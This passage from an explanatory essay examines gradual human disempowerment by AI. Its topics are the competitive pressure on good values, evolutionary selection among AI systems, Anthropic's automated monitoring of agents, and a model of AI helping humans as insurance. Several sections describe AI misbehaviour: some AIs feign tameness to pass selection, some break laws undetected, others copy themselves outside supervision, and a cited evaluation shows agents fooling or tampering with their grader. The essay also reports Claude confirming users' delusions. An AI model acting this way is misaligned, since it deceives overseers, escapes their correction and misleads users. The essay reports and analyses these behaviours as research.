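Suppose, with invented figures, that a world run by people goes badly wrong once a century on average and takes ten years to put right. A world run by an AI goes badly wrong once in 2,000 years on average, but nobody can then correct it. The human-run world spends about 9% of its time in a bad state. On average, the AI-run world spends a smaller share of its time in a bad state over periods shorter than about 400 years, and a larger share over longer periods. After 10,000 years, it has almost certainly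 gone wrong permanently.

The AI-run world could still do better if its chance of failure kept falling quickly enough, as it did when the rulers' risk halved each period. So a lasting world of low human control and high wellbeing is possible, but its AI would have to be much more reliable than a human government, because people can replace a government that fails.

### Drift in the other direction

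Societies have also drifted towards more human control. Kulveit and colleagues mention South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, and both countries became democracies after about two generations. The rulers needed educated workers, who could more easily demand a say in government. A government that could get the same work from AI would not need to risk educating its people.

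Where AI has already replaced most human work, recovering control would take more deliberate effort. People would have to know they had lost control, want it back, and have the skills to run what they took over. They would also need a way to put pressure on whoever held power, unless the holder was willing to return it. A benevolent AI could meet all of these conditions by teaching people to govern and then stepping aside. A country acting alone might also succeed if it could withstand becoming poorer or weaker than its neighbours.

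Wellbeing could recover without humans regaining control, for instance if a well-intentioned AI discovered that its policies were making people miserable. But the AI might measure misery badly, and nobody could correct it.

Preventing the loss may be easier than reversing it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation, and giving people AI delegates that argue for their interests at machine speed. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to get around a rule grows with the value of what it forbids. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

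*Memetic Capture* proposes an automatic response that doesn't depend on people feeling that something is wrong. Regulators would track how much of a country's culture people still produce, select and take part in, and how diverse AI's contribution is. A drop of more than a set amount in any of these measures within a year would trigger a review, and the AI companies would have to justify themselves. This is the kind of opposing feedback that Jedlička wants scenarios to include, but it would work only while regulators stayed independent of the companies.

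In the model of the AI adviser, an outside limit on how much a person relies on the adviser also limits how much they lose by doing so. Setting such a limit could therefore be a smaller precaution. For example, a hospital could require its doctors to read some scans without AI.

### How much people already hand over

Most measurements so far cover individual users or AI companies' own staff. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week of December 2025. They counted a person as disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality were false, their value judgements weren't really their own, or their actions conflicted with their values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

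Claude did the rating, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. The most common severe problem was that a conversation could seriously distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. This happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues found evidence that users had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. They think the last two figures are too low, because people who regret something later rarely return to the chat to say so.

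Moderate or severe potential was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (below 1%). Some users asked for word-for-word messages to send to a romantic interest, with emojis and instructions on how long to wait. After sending messages that Claude had drafted, a few users said things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowering only when it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their values. Patients reasonably defer to doctors, for example, and someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where they want.

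Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may only mean that different people were giving feedback. More worryingly, users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies that train AI to win approval may therefore encourage dependence without meaning to, which is the kind of incentive *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

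Anthropic's Economic Index tracks how people use Claude for work. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that people worked with Claude in 57% of cases and had it do the task directly in 43%. In Anthropic's January 2026 report, collaborative use still made up just over half of conversations in the Claude app, so ordinary users show no steady move towards handing over whole tasks. Businesses delegate more, with nearly eight in ten of their interactions with Claude automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*.

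The Economic Index measures personal dependence poorly. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) describes a study by Reuel and colleagues, who collected 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 consenting users of 52 AI models. The index's filters would have excluded 48% of these conversations. The excluded conversations were disproportionately about topics such as health and relationships, where Sharma and colleagues found some of the highest rates of disempowerment potential.

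The fastest recorded change is at Anthropic, which estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts under close human direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic rated its own work, using internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy, defined as finding a problem, solving it and putting the solution into use with no human involved.

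People who delegate work and supervise it keep control as long as they can still change or end the arrangement. For example, a minister who has officials draft a bill is still in control if she can understand the draft and reject it. The 26% figure would be evidence of drift only if Anthropic's staff were becoming less able to detect bad work and stop it.

Much of the supervision is automated. Around 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and an automated monitor checked all their actions before they took effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic analysed, or over 20,000 in the month. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these reach a person. This may be enough if the monitors are good, but people then depend on the monitors to know whether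 humans are still in control.

Human attention is already scarce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged in 2021–2025, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become the bottleneck. A company in this position could ship faster by reviewing less, and its competitors would then be under pressure to do the same.

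## Competition and whether good values can survive it

A company that reviews less of its code to keep up with its rivals gives up something it values for a competitive advantage. If companies, states and AI systems keep making such trades, those that care about little except winning could end up with everything. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Competition rewards power, meaning whatever helps a competitor survive, grow and beat the others.
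2. Power and goodness are different things, so there will be chances to gain power by giving up some goodness.
3. Competitors who take these chances gain ground on those who refuse.
4. If competition lasts, the gains add up until the holders of good values have almost no influence.
5. A world without their influence contains little that is good.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a looser version in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025. His examples of good things include consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. Competition might remove consciousness if workers without it did the same job for less, much as a demanding firm removes holidays. Carlsmith is asking about the very long term, so the argument could be sound even if the next hundred years went well.

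### Star settlers, fish farms and states

Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) applies an early version of this argument to space settlement. In his model, small spacecraft called seeds land at stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce ownership of an unsettled star, so the first seed to arrive gets it. Colonies differ in their values and act on them. Eventually, the only colonists left at the frontier are those who keep up the highest sustainable average speed, regardless of what the first settlers wanted.

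In the proof, x is the distance from one colony to the next, T is the time between generations, and G is the average number of new colonies that each frontier colony founds. The frontier moves at speed x/T. If G were above 1, some colonists could leave a little earlier, found fewer colonies, and pull ahead without dying out. So the only frontier that nobody can overtake has the largest x/T for which G is at least 1. At that frontier G equals 1, so on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to settle another star.

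Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colony lands with the resources to build one seed for a new colony, and that its resources double every year. Seeds fly 10 light-years at half the speed of light, and one in a thousand survives. A colony that launches after 10 years can send about a thousand seeds, enough to replace itself, and each generation takes 30 years. A colony that waits 15 years founds 33 new colonies instead of one, but its descendants fall 5 years further behind the faster colonies with every generation. After a hundred generations they are 500 years late, and others have already settled the stars ahead of them. Colonies that delayed each launch by one year to make music would be 100 years late after the same number of generations.

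Hanson's model predicts few colonists and vast unused resources behind the frontier, because anyone who falls behind hurries to catch up instead of settling down to use them.

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) applied the argument to minds. In one scenario, uploaded people hand more and more of their thinking to standard modules that do it better, until complex organisations remain but nobody in them is conscious. In another, minds stay conscious but lose humour, games and love, because competitors who only work earn more.

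Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) made the idea widely known and named competition after Moloch, a god who demands sacrifices. In one of its examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each could earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if all the owners use one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches his filter off earns $999 while the others earn $699, so the others soon do the same, and the lake ends up as dirty as before.

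MacInnes made a similar argument about states at a workshop in 2025, which Schaeffer (2025) summarises in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. A society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition selects among institutions. A technology that looks harmless can then lower wellbeing by giving an advantage to institutions that limit wellbeing. Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The claim that competition selects among institutions does seem close to a platitude, but it doesn't imply that competition selects the ones that make people worse off. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a direct reply by Liam Patell. He used evolutionary game theory to argue that competing states can settle into equilibria that preserve their citizens'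 welfare, for example when there are only two states.

### Workers and the values they serve

Carlsmith thinks human workers clearly can't compete in the long run. Once technology is as advanced as it can get, biological humans are very unlikely to be the most efficient at almost any job. People might still prefer human priests and poets, but this helps human workers only if those people have money.

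He then separates three things that usually go together: labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the parents supply the values, the guard supplies the labour, and the children are what the values are about. Most workers today supply both the labour and the values, and much of what they value is their own welfare. After AGI, machines could do all the work on behalf of human values. Everyone might have an AI that earned money and fought battles, then gave its owner resources to spend on a good life. Carlsmith calls this strange in many ways, but it shows that human values could stay competitive even after human labour no longer was.

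A world like this could stay on the high-control side of the map with nobody employed, as long as the AIs really did serve their owners. Making them do so may take extra time and money, which AI researchers call an alignment tax. One reason is that goodness is hard to measure, so it is easier to build a machine that maximises clicks than a good one. Good values may also be a competitive disadvantage in themselves, because even a perfectly aligned AI that refuses to lie will lose some contests to one that lies. Carlsmith thinks this second disadvantage is the clearest explanation of why arguments like *Gradual Disempowerment* still worry people who imagine that alignment has been solved.

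### Races that a treaty could end

Some competition leaves every participant worse off than an available alternative, by the participants' own standards. Examples include the fish farms and arms races in which both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. Nobody wants the bad result in these cases, so the solution is an agreement people can trust. A fish farm owner gains only $299 a month by switching off his filter, so a monthly fine of $300 would keep the lake clean. Agreements between great powers are much harder to enforce, but Carlsmith hopes better technology will make credible commitments easier.

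The same logic applies to settling space. Suppose a good civilisation is racing a rival to settle 100 galaxies, and each can burn part of the matter in its galaxies to travel faster. If both burn matter or neither does, each gets 50 galaxies. If only one does, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. The table shows how much matter the good civilisation has left at the end, measured in galaxies. The numbers are invented.

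| Who burns | Burning uses 40% of each galaxy | Burning uses 95% of each galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| Both | 30 | 2.5 |
| Only the good civilisation | 54 | 4.5 |
| Only the rival | 10 | 10 |

If the rival is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to turn matter into paperclips, its results mirror those in the table, because it needs matter as much as the good civilisation does. If burning uses 40%, each side does better by burning, whatever the other does. They end up with 30 each when they could have had 50, so both would welcome a treaty. If burning uses 95%, they don't need a treaty, because either side would end up with far less by burning, even if the other didn't burn.

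Carlsmith complains that Alexander's essay doesn't distinguish well enough the problems that an agreement would solve from those it wouldn't. In another of Alexander's examples, rats on an island have time for art until the island fills up and a sect that gives up art for foraging replaces the rest. Rats who all loved art could agree to limit births, but a sect that never cared about art would have no reason to agree.

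### Copying a rival's strategy

Where no agreement is possible, the holders of good values might still keep up by doing whatever their rivals do. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, put this as a claim about AIs with unwanted goals: for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable strategy that would gain it about as much flexible influence. Influence is "flexible" if the group can decide later what to use it for.

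The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second. An extra mark on the board never hurts, so the first player would always win too. Both players can't win, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof works because the rules treat both players alike, and it is far from obvious that the contest for the future does.

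Wei Dai objected to Christiano in the comments that people can't copy a subtle strategy they don't understand. Dai added that an AI which goes along with its owner's mistakes will do much worse than one that correctly understands the owner's goals and plans for them directly, especially if unaligned AIs can exploit those mistakes. Christiano replied that the owner doesn't need to choose the strategy, and that it would be enough to tell the AI to make money and leave the owner in control of the money. But the owner would then have to trust the AI, since someone who doesn't understand the strategy will also struggle to check who is in control. Christiano was more worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

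Carlsmith's main counterexample is a rival with power-maximising values, which prize growth and resource consumption for their own sake. He calls such rivals "locusts", though he later said he regretted the word because it implies they are pests. They would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would think this crazy, because it wants to use the galaxy to make paperclips.

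In the table's example, a power-maximiser counts only the galaxies it seizes, not the matter left in them, so it burns whether burning uses 40% or 95% of that matter. Burning gets it 90 galaxies instead of 50 against a rival that holds back, and 50 instead of 10 against one that burns. It gains nothing from a treaty to hold back, because it gets 50 galaxies whether both sides burn or neither does. If burning uses 40%, the good civilisation can burn too and keep 30 galaxies' worth of matter. If burning uses 95%, burning too would win it 50 galaxies but leave only 2.5 galaxies' worth of matter, so it does better to hold back and accept 10, leaving the power-maximiser the other 90.

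How much a 1% difference in speed matters depends on how far apart the two civilisations start. Suppose they set out at the same time from points a distance d apart, and the power-maximiser is faster by a fraction ε. The slower civilisation keeps its lead longest in the direction directly away from its rival, where it arrives first out to a distance s. The two travel times are equal at that distance, so s = (s + d)/(1 + ε), which gives s = d/ε. If they start 10 light-years apart and ε is 1%, the slower civilisation gets nothing beyond 1,000 light-years, a small part of the Milky Way. If they start a billion light-years apart, s is 100 billion light-years. No probe could ever travel that far because the universe is expanding, so the slower civilisation would lose only some territory along the border.

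### Other handicaps

Good values could be a disadvantage in several other ways. Carlsmith's examples are:

- A rival may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when a good agent isn't.
- The most effective strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny.
- Good agents have to protect frail biological humans, which gives their enemies something to threaten.
- Agents that don't care what their successors value save the cost of preventing value drift.
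- Bad values may be easier to persuade others to adopt.
- Agents that don't stop to reflect can act sooner, even if they would regret the result.

A commenter on the copy of the talk on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that a race to launch space probes would especially hurt anyone who wanted time to think first. The commenter also mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. If vacuum decay can be triggered, a group with few resources could ruin the future for everyone unless everywhere was policed.

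Only some of these handicaps build up over time. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and the good one immediately spends half of its own on shelters for humans. If both then grow at the same rate, the good group's share of total resources falls to a third and stays there. If instead its moral constraints let its rival's resources grow 1% faster each year, its share falls to 27% after a century and to 0.7% after five centuries. Keeping humans safe may be closer to a one-off loss, since a fixed population needs a shrinking share of a growing economy. Refusing to use the most effective methods is more likely to slow growth every year, and the argument depends on handicaps that build up in this way.

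Carlsmith admits that it is slightly cheating to test good values against whichever rival would beat them. A bad agent might also have moral constraints, or fragile creatures of its own to protect. The assumption that good agents can copy any strategy is very strong if it covers every possible rival, but it only needs to hold for the rivals that actually arise. Competitors also don't form a single ranking. A shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land, so some opponent may be well placed to beat even a ruthless agent.

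### What it costs to carry good values

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, accepts that a civilisation might meet power-maximising rivals but argues that their advantage would be small. He imagines one civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and another that wants only to expand. Both send out self-copying probes, which need an AI, maps of the stars and a large library of technology. An instruction to create happy lives later, or to obey orders that arrive after the frontier has moved on, might take up a billionth of the probe's memory, which is itself a small part of its mass. Shulman suggests that the extra load would slow the probe by about one part in a trillion, so it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind its rivals over 10 billion light-years.

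If ε is one in a trillion and the starting distance d is 10 light-years, d/ε is 10 trillion light-years. This is a thousand times farther than the 10 billion light-years in Shulman's example, so each side would get about half of the galaxies within reach. The argument depends on the reachable universe being finite, because in an endless universe even this tiny handicap would eventually be decisive.

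Refusing to burn galaxies is a separate disadvantage from carrying an instruction. Shulman answers that the good civilisation should also burn them for as long as this increases the eventual number of happy lives. It would have no reason to burn the last galaxies it reached, because there would be nowhere left to go. Most of a sphere's volume lies near its surface, so a civilisation that stopped burning galaxies early would spare many of them. If galaxies are evenly spread and the civilisation stops burning them halfway to its final boundary, seven-eighths of its galaxies survive. If it stops after 90% of the distance, 27% survive.

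During the race, the two civilisations would look almost identical on a control-by-wellbeing map, even though a few lines of stored instructions would give them different futures. Both would be consuming everything to go faster, and neither would be producing much happiness.

Hanson replied to Shulman that the plan could work but would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is easier than finding a patient human. His case also relies on machines rarely making errors when they copy themselves. The arithmetic of redundant copies supports this for stored data, but less clearly for minds that learn. *Space races* gives another reason to expect less selection than in Hanson's model. Hanson's colonists make short hops over many generations, whereas probes that fly very long distances go through only a few generations, so selection has little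 time to change their values.

Another reader pointed out that the good civilisation would have to defend its galaxies, and that the probes might suffer. Shulman thought the suffering would be small compared with the later happiness, because a probe is mostly fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation. Even if he is right about everything, a future in which power-maximisers take half the universe is only half as good as one in which they take none.

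The commenter who raised vacuum decay also denies that the gains keep adding up, but for a different reason, which is that space may favour defenders. The commenter thinks there is about an 80% chance that it does, and infers that ignoring power-maximisers altogether would lose around 20% of the future's value in expectation. That 20% follows if power-maximisers take everything when attackers have the advantage and nothing when defenders do. But a power-maximiser could reach unclaimed galaxies first and then defend them. If it got half of them this way when defenders have the advantage, the expected loss would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100%, or 60%. The 20% figure therefore fits best if power-maximisers start with only a small share of resources. Even a 20% loss would be enormous, and the commenter agrees that serious precautions are worth taking while the question is open.

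### When competition produces cooperation

Beren Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, claims that power and goodness diverge less often than the argument assumes. He considers a world of perhaps trillions of competing AIs, in which none ever gains control. Alexander fears that such AIs would copy themselves until resources ran short, and that competition would then turn them all into identical maximisers of power.

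Millidge answers that nature is already like this, yet it remains diverse. Plankton compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, but no super-plankton has replaced the rest. Energy that an organism spends on one ability isn't available for another, so organisms specialise. A species that becomes very common also creates an opening for others that are good at countering it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. These are good reasons to expect variety, but variety doesn't guarantee anything of value, as Millidge accepts when he says that plankton presumably have no values.

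His stronger evidence is that human values also came out of competition. A group whose members help each other can beat people who fight alone, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Anger leads people to punish cheats, and curiosity leads creatures to explore. Cultures later turned these drives into ideas such as justice and duty. If competition destroyed everything good, it is hard to see how it could have produced creatures who care about goodness.

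Cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions, however, and Millidge isn't sure that AIs would meet them.

| Condition | Why it favours values like ours | How AIs could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | The weak can unite against a bully | One AI could become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from cooperation | Both sides benefit from a deal | AIs with single, opposed goals would have little to trade |
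| A risk of cheating | Honesty and fairness keep cheats in check | AIs that could read each other's minds might not need such values |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | AIs could remember more and live longer, which favours cooperation |
| Good communication | Large groups can make agreements | AIs could share thoughts directly, which also favours cooperation |
| Limited computing power | Simple rules like "don't steal" save effort | AIs might calculate in every case whether cheating pays |

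Equal power matters most for humans, as a standard repeated game illustrates. Two agents each get 3 per meeting if both cooperate. If one cheats, it gets 5 once, but its partner never cooperates again and each then gets 1 per meeting. If δ is the chance that they meet again, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is better when δ is above 50%. Now suppose one agent is an AI that can get 2.9 per meeting without its partner's help, instead of 1. Cooperating is then better for the AI only if δ is above 95%. If it can get 3 or more alone, cooperating is never better.

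Competition may therefore make AIs kind to each other but not to humans, who would have little to offer them. Markets, the usual example of competition that serves people, have the same limit. When asked about them, Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever can pay, and that the buyer and seller could be two unconscious AIs making a mutually profitable deal about staples and paperclips.

Millidge also cites liberalism, which let people with different beliefs work together and helped liberal societies outcompete most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He wonders whether AIs might invent something similar. Carlsmith is wary of this kind of evidence because a century or so of success covers only a small sample of possible political systems, and an untried one might be both crueller and more effective.

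Millidge also thinks a world of many AIs might not last. AIs could merge or send out copies of themselves, which would remove the problem of disloyal generals and officials that has limited every empire so far. He expects the probability of a singleton to grow over time, since he sees no way out of one once it forms. He thinks a singleton formed by voluntary mergers would need values that many minds could accept, so it would be less likely to care only about paperclips. He says he doesn't have really good answers, but for now he suggests aligning as many AIs as possible, so that they have reason to unite against the few that aren't aligned, and connecting human brains to machines so that people can take part.

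### What a world of power-maximisers might contain

Carlsmith assumes that a good future needs powerful agents who are trying to bring it about, though he isn't certain of this. Even if good values lose, some good things might survive because they are useful.

Power-maximisers in a competitive world would have to build spaceships and solve new problems faster than their rivals, so they would keep learning and couldn't be mindless goo. Their world would contain a great deal of consciousness if any mind that can model itself and reflect on its own thoughts is conscious, but nobody knows whether all such minds are. Carlsmith is more doubtful about pleasure, which would have to come simply from agents getting what they want. He doesn't find missiles very beautiful, although some people think that anything well made for its purpose is beautiful. Cooperation might be common, although it wouldn't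 extend to the weak. The world might also be as varied as an ecosystem, which would make it better than one optimal design repeated endlessly.

Two things that go together in ordinary conditions can separate when someone maximises one of them. Exercise and health go together for most people, but a training plan that maximised hours of exercise would injure almost anyone. Similarly, consciousness might accompany intelligence in every creature we know and still be absent from the most efficient designs. Carlsmith also gives no reason to think the experiences in such a world would be pleasant, and the wars between power-maximisers would continue.

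He compares the possible result to nature today, which some people admire and others find appalling. His doubts show that a world without good values in charge need not be worthless. He still considers it plausible that unrestrained competition would end very badly, and he thinks this is reason enough not to simply let it run.

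## Natural selection among AI systems

Competition can change a population even if none of its members is trying to win. Bacteria that happen to survive an antibiotic leave more descendants, and before long most of the population is resistant. If AI systems change in the same way, their behaviour may eventually depend more on which systems get copied than on what their makers intended.

### Three conditions and a selfish result

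The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions that together are enough for natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), later individuals must resemble the earlier ones they come from (inheritance), and some variants must leave more copies than others (differences in reproduction). The conditions don't require genes or living things. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will meet all three.

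AI systems vary because companies, armies and individuals adapt them for different jobs. New systems inherit traits from old ones because developers adjust previous versions or reuse their data and training methods. Systems reproduce at different rates because people copy and imitate some and abandon others. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users, and Microsoft's replacement runs on the same underlying technology as its rival, Chrome.

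Small advantages add up quickly when generations are short. If 1% of AIs have a trait that lets them leave 10% more copies per generation than the rest, they become the majority after 49 generations. That would take about 1,200 years for a species that reproduces every 25 years, but about 25 years for AIs with a new version every six months. Hendrycks expects AIs to go through generations much faster than this once they can modify themselves.

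He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. No lion is trying to spread its genes, but a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens people's attempts to control the result. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, even if some developers succeed in building altruistic ones.

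To illustrate the first premise, he imagines one AI told never to break the law and another told not to get caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will generally do better. An AI that a company relies on every day is also more likely to survive than one the company can easily switch off.

The evidence for the second premise is mostly historical. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers have since moved to systems that learn for themselves, which perform much better but are harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up some safety for performance, but not that the resulting systems are more selfish.

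Animals sometimes help others, mainly relatives and partners who return the favour. Hendrycks doubts that either kind of altruism would protect humans from far more capable AIs.

### Breeding and going feral

Domestic dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, and many are gentle and obedient because people stopped aggressive dogs from breeding. Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that AI development resembles dog breeding more than evolution in the wild. Meeting the three conditions means that selection is taking place, but doesn't determine which traits it favours. They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection": he shows that AIs meet the minimal conditions, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

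Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The most important difference between AI development and the evolution of wild animals is that people decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving slightly different copies of itself. Developers also borrow ideas from rival lineages, replace whole designs at once, and can partly predict what a change will do.

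Domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, because people have bred dogs to fight and may also want AIs that kill. Their safety therefore depends on what their breeders want. Boudry and Friederich point out that competition can reward safety, as it has in aviation. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 led to costly legal settlements, which contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and its makers understand it less well.

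The comparison with aviation is also weak because an airline suffers along with its passengers when a plane crashes, whereas a company whose AI breaks the law undetected may profit while others are harmed. The company could prefer the selfish AI and breed it deliberately. Boudry and Friederich's objection refutes the idea that selection alone makes AIs selfish, but it doesn't rule out selfish AIs that suit their owners.

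An AI could also pretend to be tame if it understood how people were selecting it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with a reason to pretend must already be selfish, so pretending can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that for deception to evolve by Darwinian selection, it would have to build up over many generations without the AI's designers managing to counter it. This is a good answer to the evolutionary argument, but it gives little reassurance about AIs that become deceptive in some other way.

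If AIs began copying themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, they would have "gone feral" and the comparison with breeding would no longer hold. If the copies also varied and competed for money and computing power, blind selection could take over, which Boudry and Friederich agree would be very dangerous. The change could be gradual. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates, and people might likewise keep approving new AIs while other AIs designed and tested them.

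Boudry and Friederich think that even independent AIs might escape blind selection, because very intelligent ones could plan their own successors. A single AI in charge of everything could escape selection this way. But if many AIs compete, those whose plans produce more copies will make up a growing share of the population. The overall outcome may then be unplanned, even if each lineage plans carefully.

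Boudry still thinks AI could become dangerous if blind selection shaped it. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he calls Darwinian selection "a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures" and says it works in computers as well as in living things. He is more sceptical of the claim that any sufficiently intelligent system will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He and Hendrycks therefore agree about what blind selection could do but disagree about whether AI development is heading towards it.

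### Helping humans as insurance

AIs might compete to reproduce while still needing people to repair them. The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat humans kindly because their existence would depend on ours. The preprint *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 18 November 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when this would be true.

Even if AIs depend on people for repairs, selection favours helping only if people give helpful AIs something that they don't give the others. If helpful AIs made society richer and society then repaired every AI equally well, unhelpful AIs would get the same repairs without helping.

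In the model, an AI instance is a fixed amount of computing power, and a lineage is a family of instances that share a policy, software and infrastructure. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year. Each instance either uses some of its resources to provide a service to people, leaving fewer for making copies, or uses all of them to make copies. Lineages differ in the share of their instances that provide a service, and each lineage passes its share on to the next generation.

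In a normal generation, helping people slightly lowers an AI instance's fitness without any benefit. But sometimes a shock hits a whole lineage at once, such as a flaw in its shared software, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. Instances then need repair to survive and reproduce, and people are more likely to repair those that have helped them, so helping acts as insurance against shocks.

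If people provide only repairs and no rewards in normal times, the share of helpful instances that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r, with r = 2s − 1.

If the formula gives a number below 0, the share is 0, and if it gives a number above 1, the share is 1. The symbols mean the following:

- f* is the share of helpful instances in the lineage that grows fastest in the long run.
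- p is the probability of a shock in each AI generation.
- c is the cost of helping, as a fraction of the resources an instance could have spent on copies.
- s is people's accuracy. They repair a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s.
- r is the difference between those two probabilities. It is 1 if people never make a mistake and 0 if they choose at random, in which case the formula doesn't apply and f* is 0.
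- h_A is self-repair, the average number of copies an instance leaves after a shock without human help.
- h_H is human repair, the number of extra copies an instance leaves if people repair it.

The first term is the value of helping as insurance, which is greater when shocks are common and helping takes few resources. The second subtracts the repairs that humans mistakenly give to unhelpful instances. The third subtracts the protection that a lineage can provide for itself.

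The formula comes from maximising long-run growth. Growth compounds, so the lineage that eventually outnumbers the rest is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth per generation. Let f be a lineage's share of helpful instances, and m the number of copies an unhelpful instance leaves in a normal generation. The average number of copies per instance is (1 − s)h_H + h_A + f·r·h_H after a shock and m(1 − fc) in a normal generation. The quantity to maximise is therefore

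p log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f·r·h_H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)].

At the maximum, the gain from slightly more helping equals the loss, which gives

p·r·h_H(1 − fc) = (1 − p)c[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f·r·h_H].

Solving this for f gives the formula, and m drops out.

Suppose a shock occurs in 2% of generations (p = 0.02), helping costs 5% (c = 0.05), and people never make a mistake (s = 1). If the AIs can't repair themselves, f* is 0.02/0.05, or 0.40. The table covers 100 generations, including two shocks, and shows why a lineage does best with a mixture.

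| Share of instances that help | Final size, compared with the 40% lineage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 40% | 100% |
| 100% | 30% |

A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first shock, which wipes it out. A lineage in which every instance helps survives shocks best, but helping slows its growth in the 98 normal generations by more than the protection is worth.

The selected share falls as AIs get better at repairing themselves. In this example it is 0.40 − 0.98(h_A/h_H), where h_A/h_H is the effectiveness of self-repair relative to human repair. The share is 0.204 when this ratio is 0.2, and zero when the ratio is above 0.408. Selection can therefore stop favouring any help while people are still more than twice as good as AIs at repairing AIs.

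Human mistakes have a similar effect. Without self-repair, the share is about 0.35 if people are 95% accurate, 0.28 if they are 90% accurate, and zero below about 78%. High accuracy may be hard to achieve. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

People could also reward helpful AIs in normal times, for example with data, hardware or money. If B is the reward as a fraction of normal output, selection favours helping all the time whenever rB is at least c. In the example, a reward of 5% would be enough. This resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals evolve to help relatives when the benefit, multiplied by how closely they are related, exceeds the cost. Rewards could be more reliable than repairs because they work even if shocks are rare, but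 people would have to keep providing them as the number of AIs grew.

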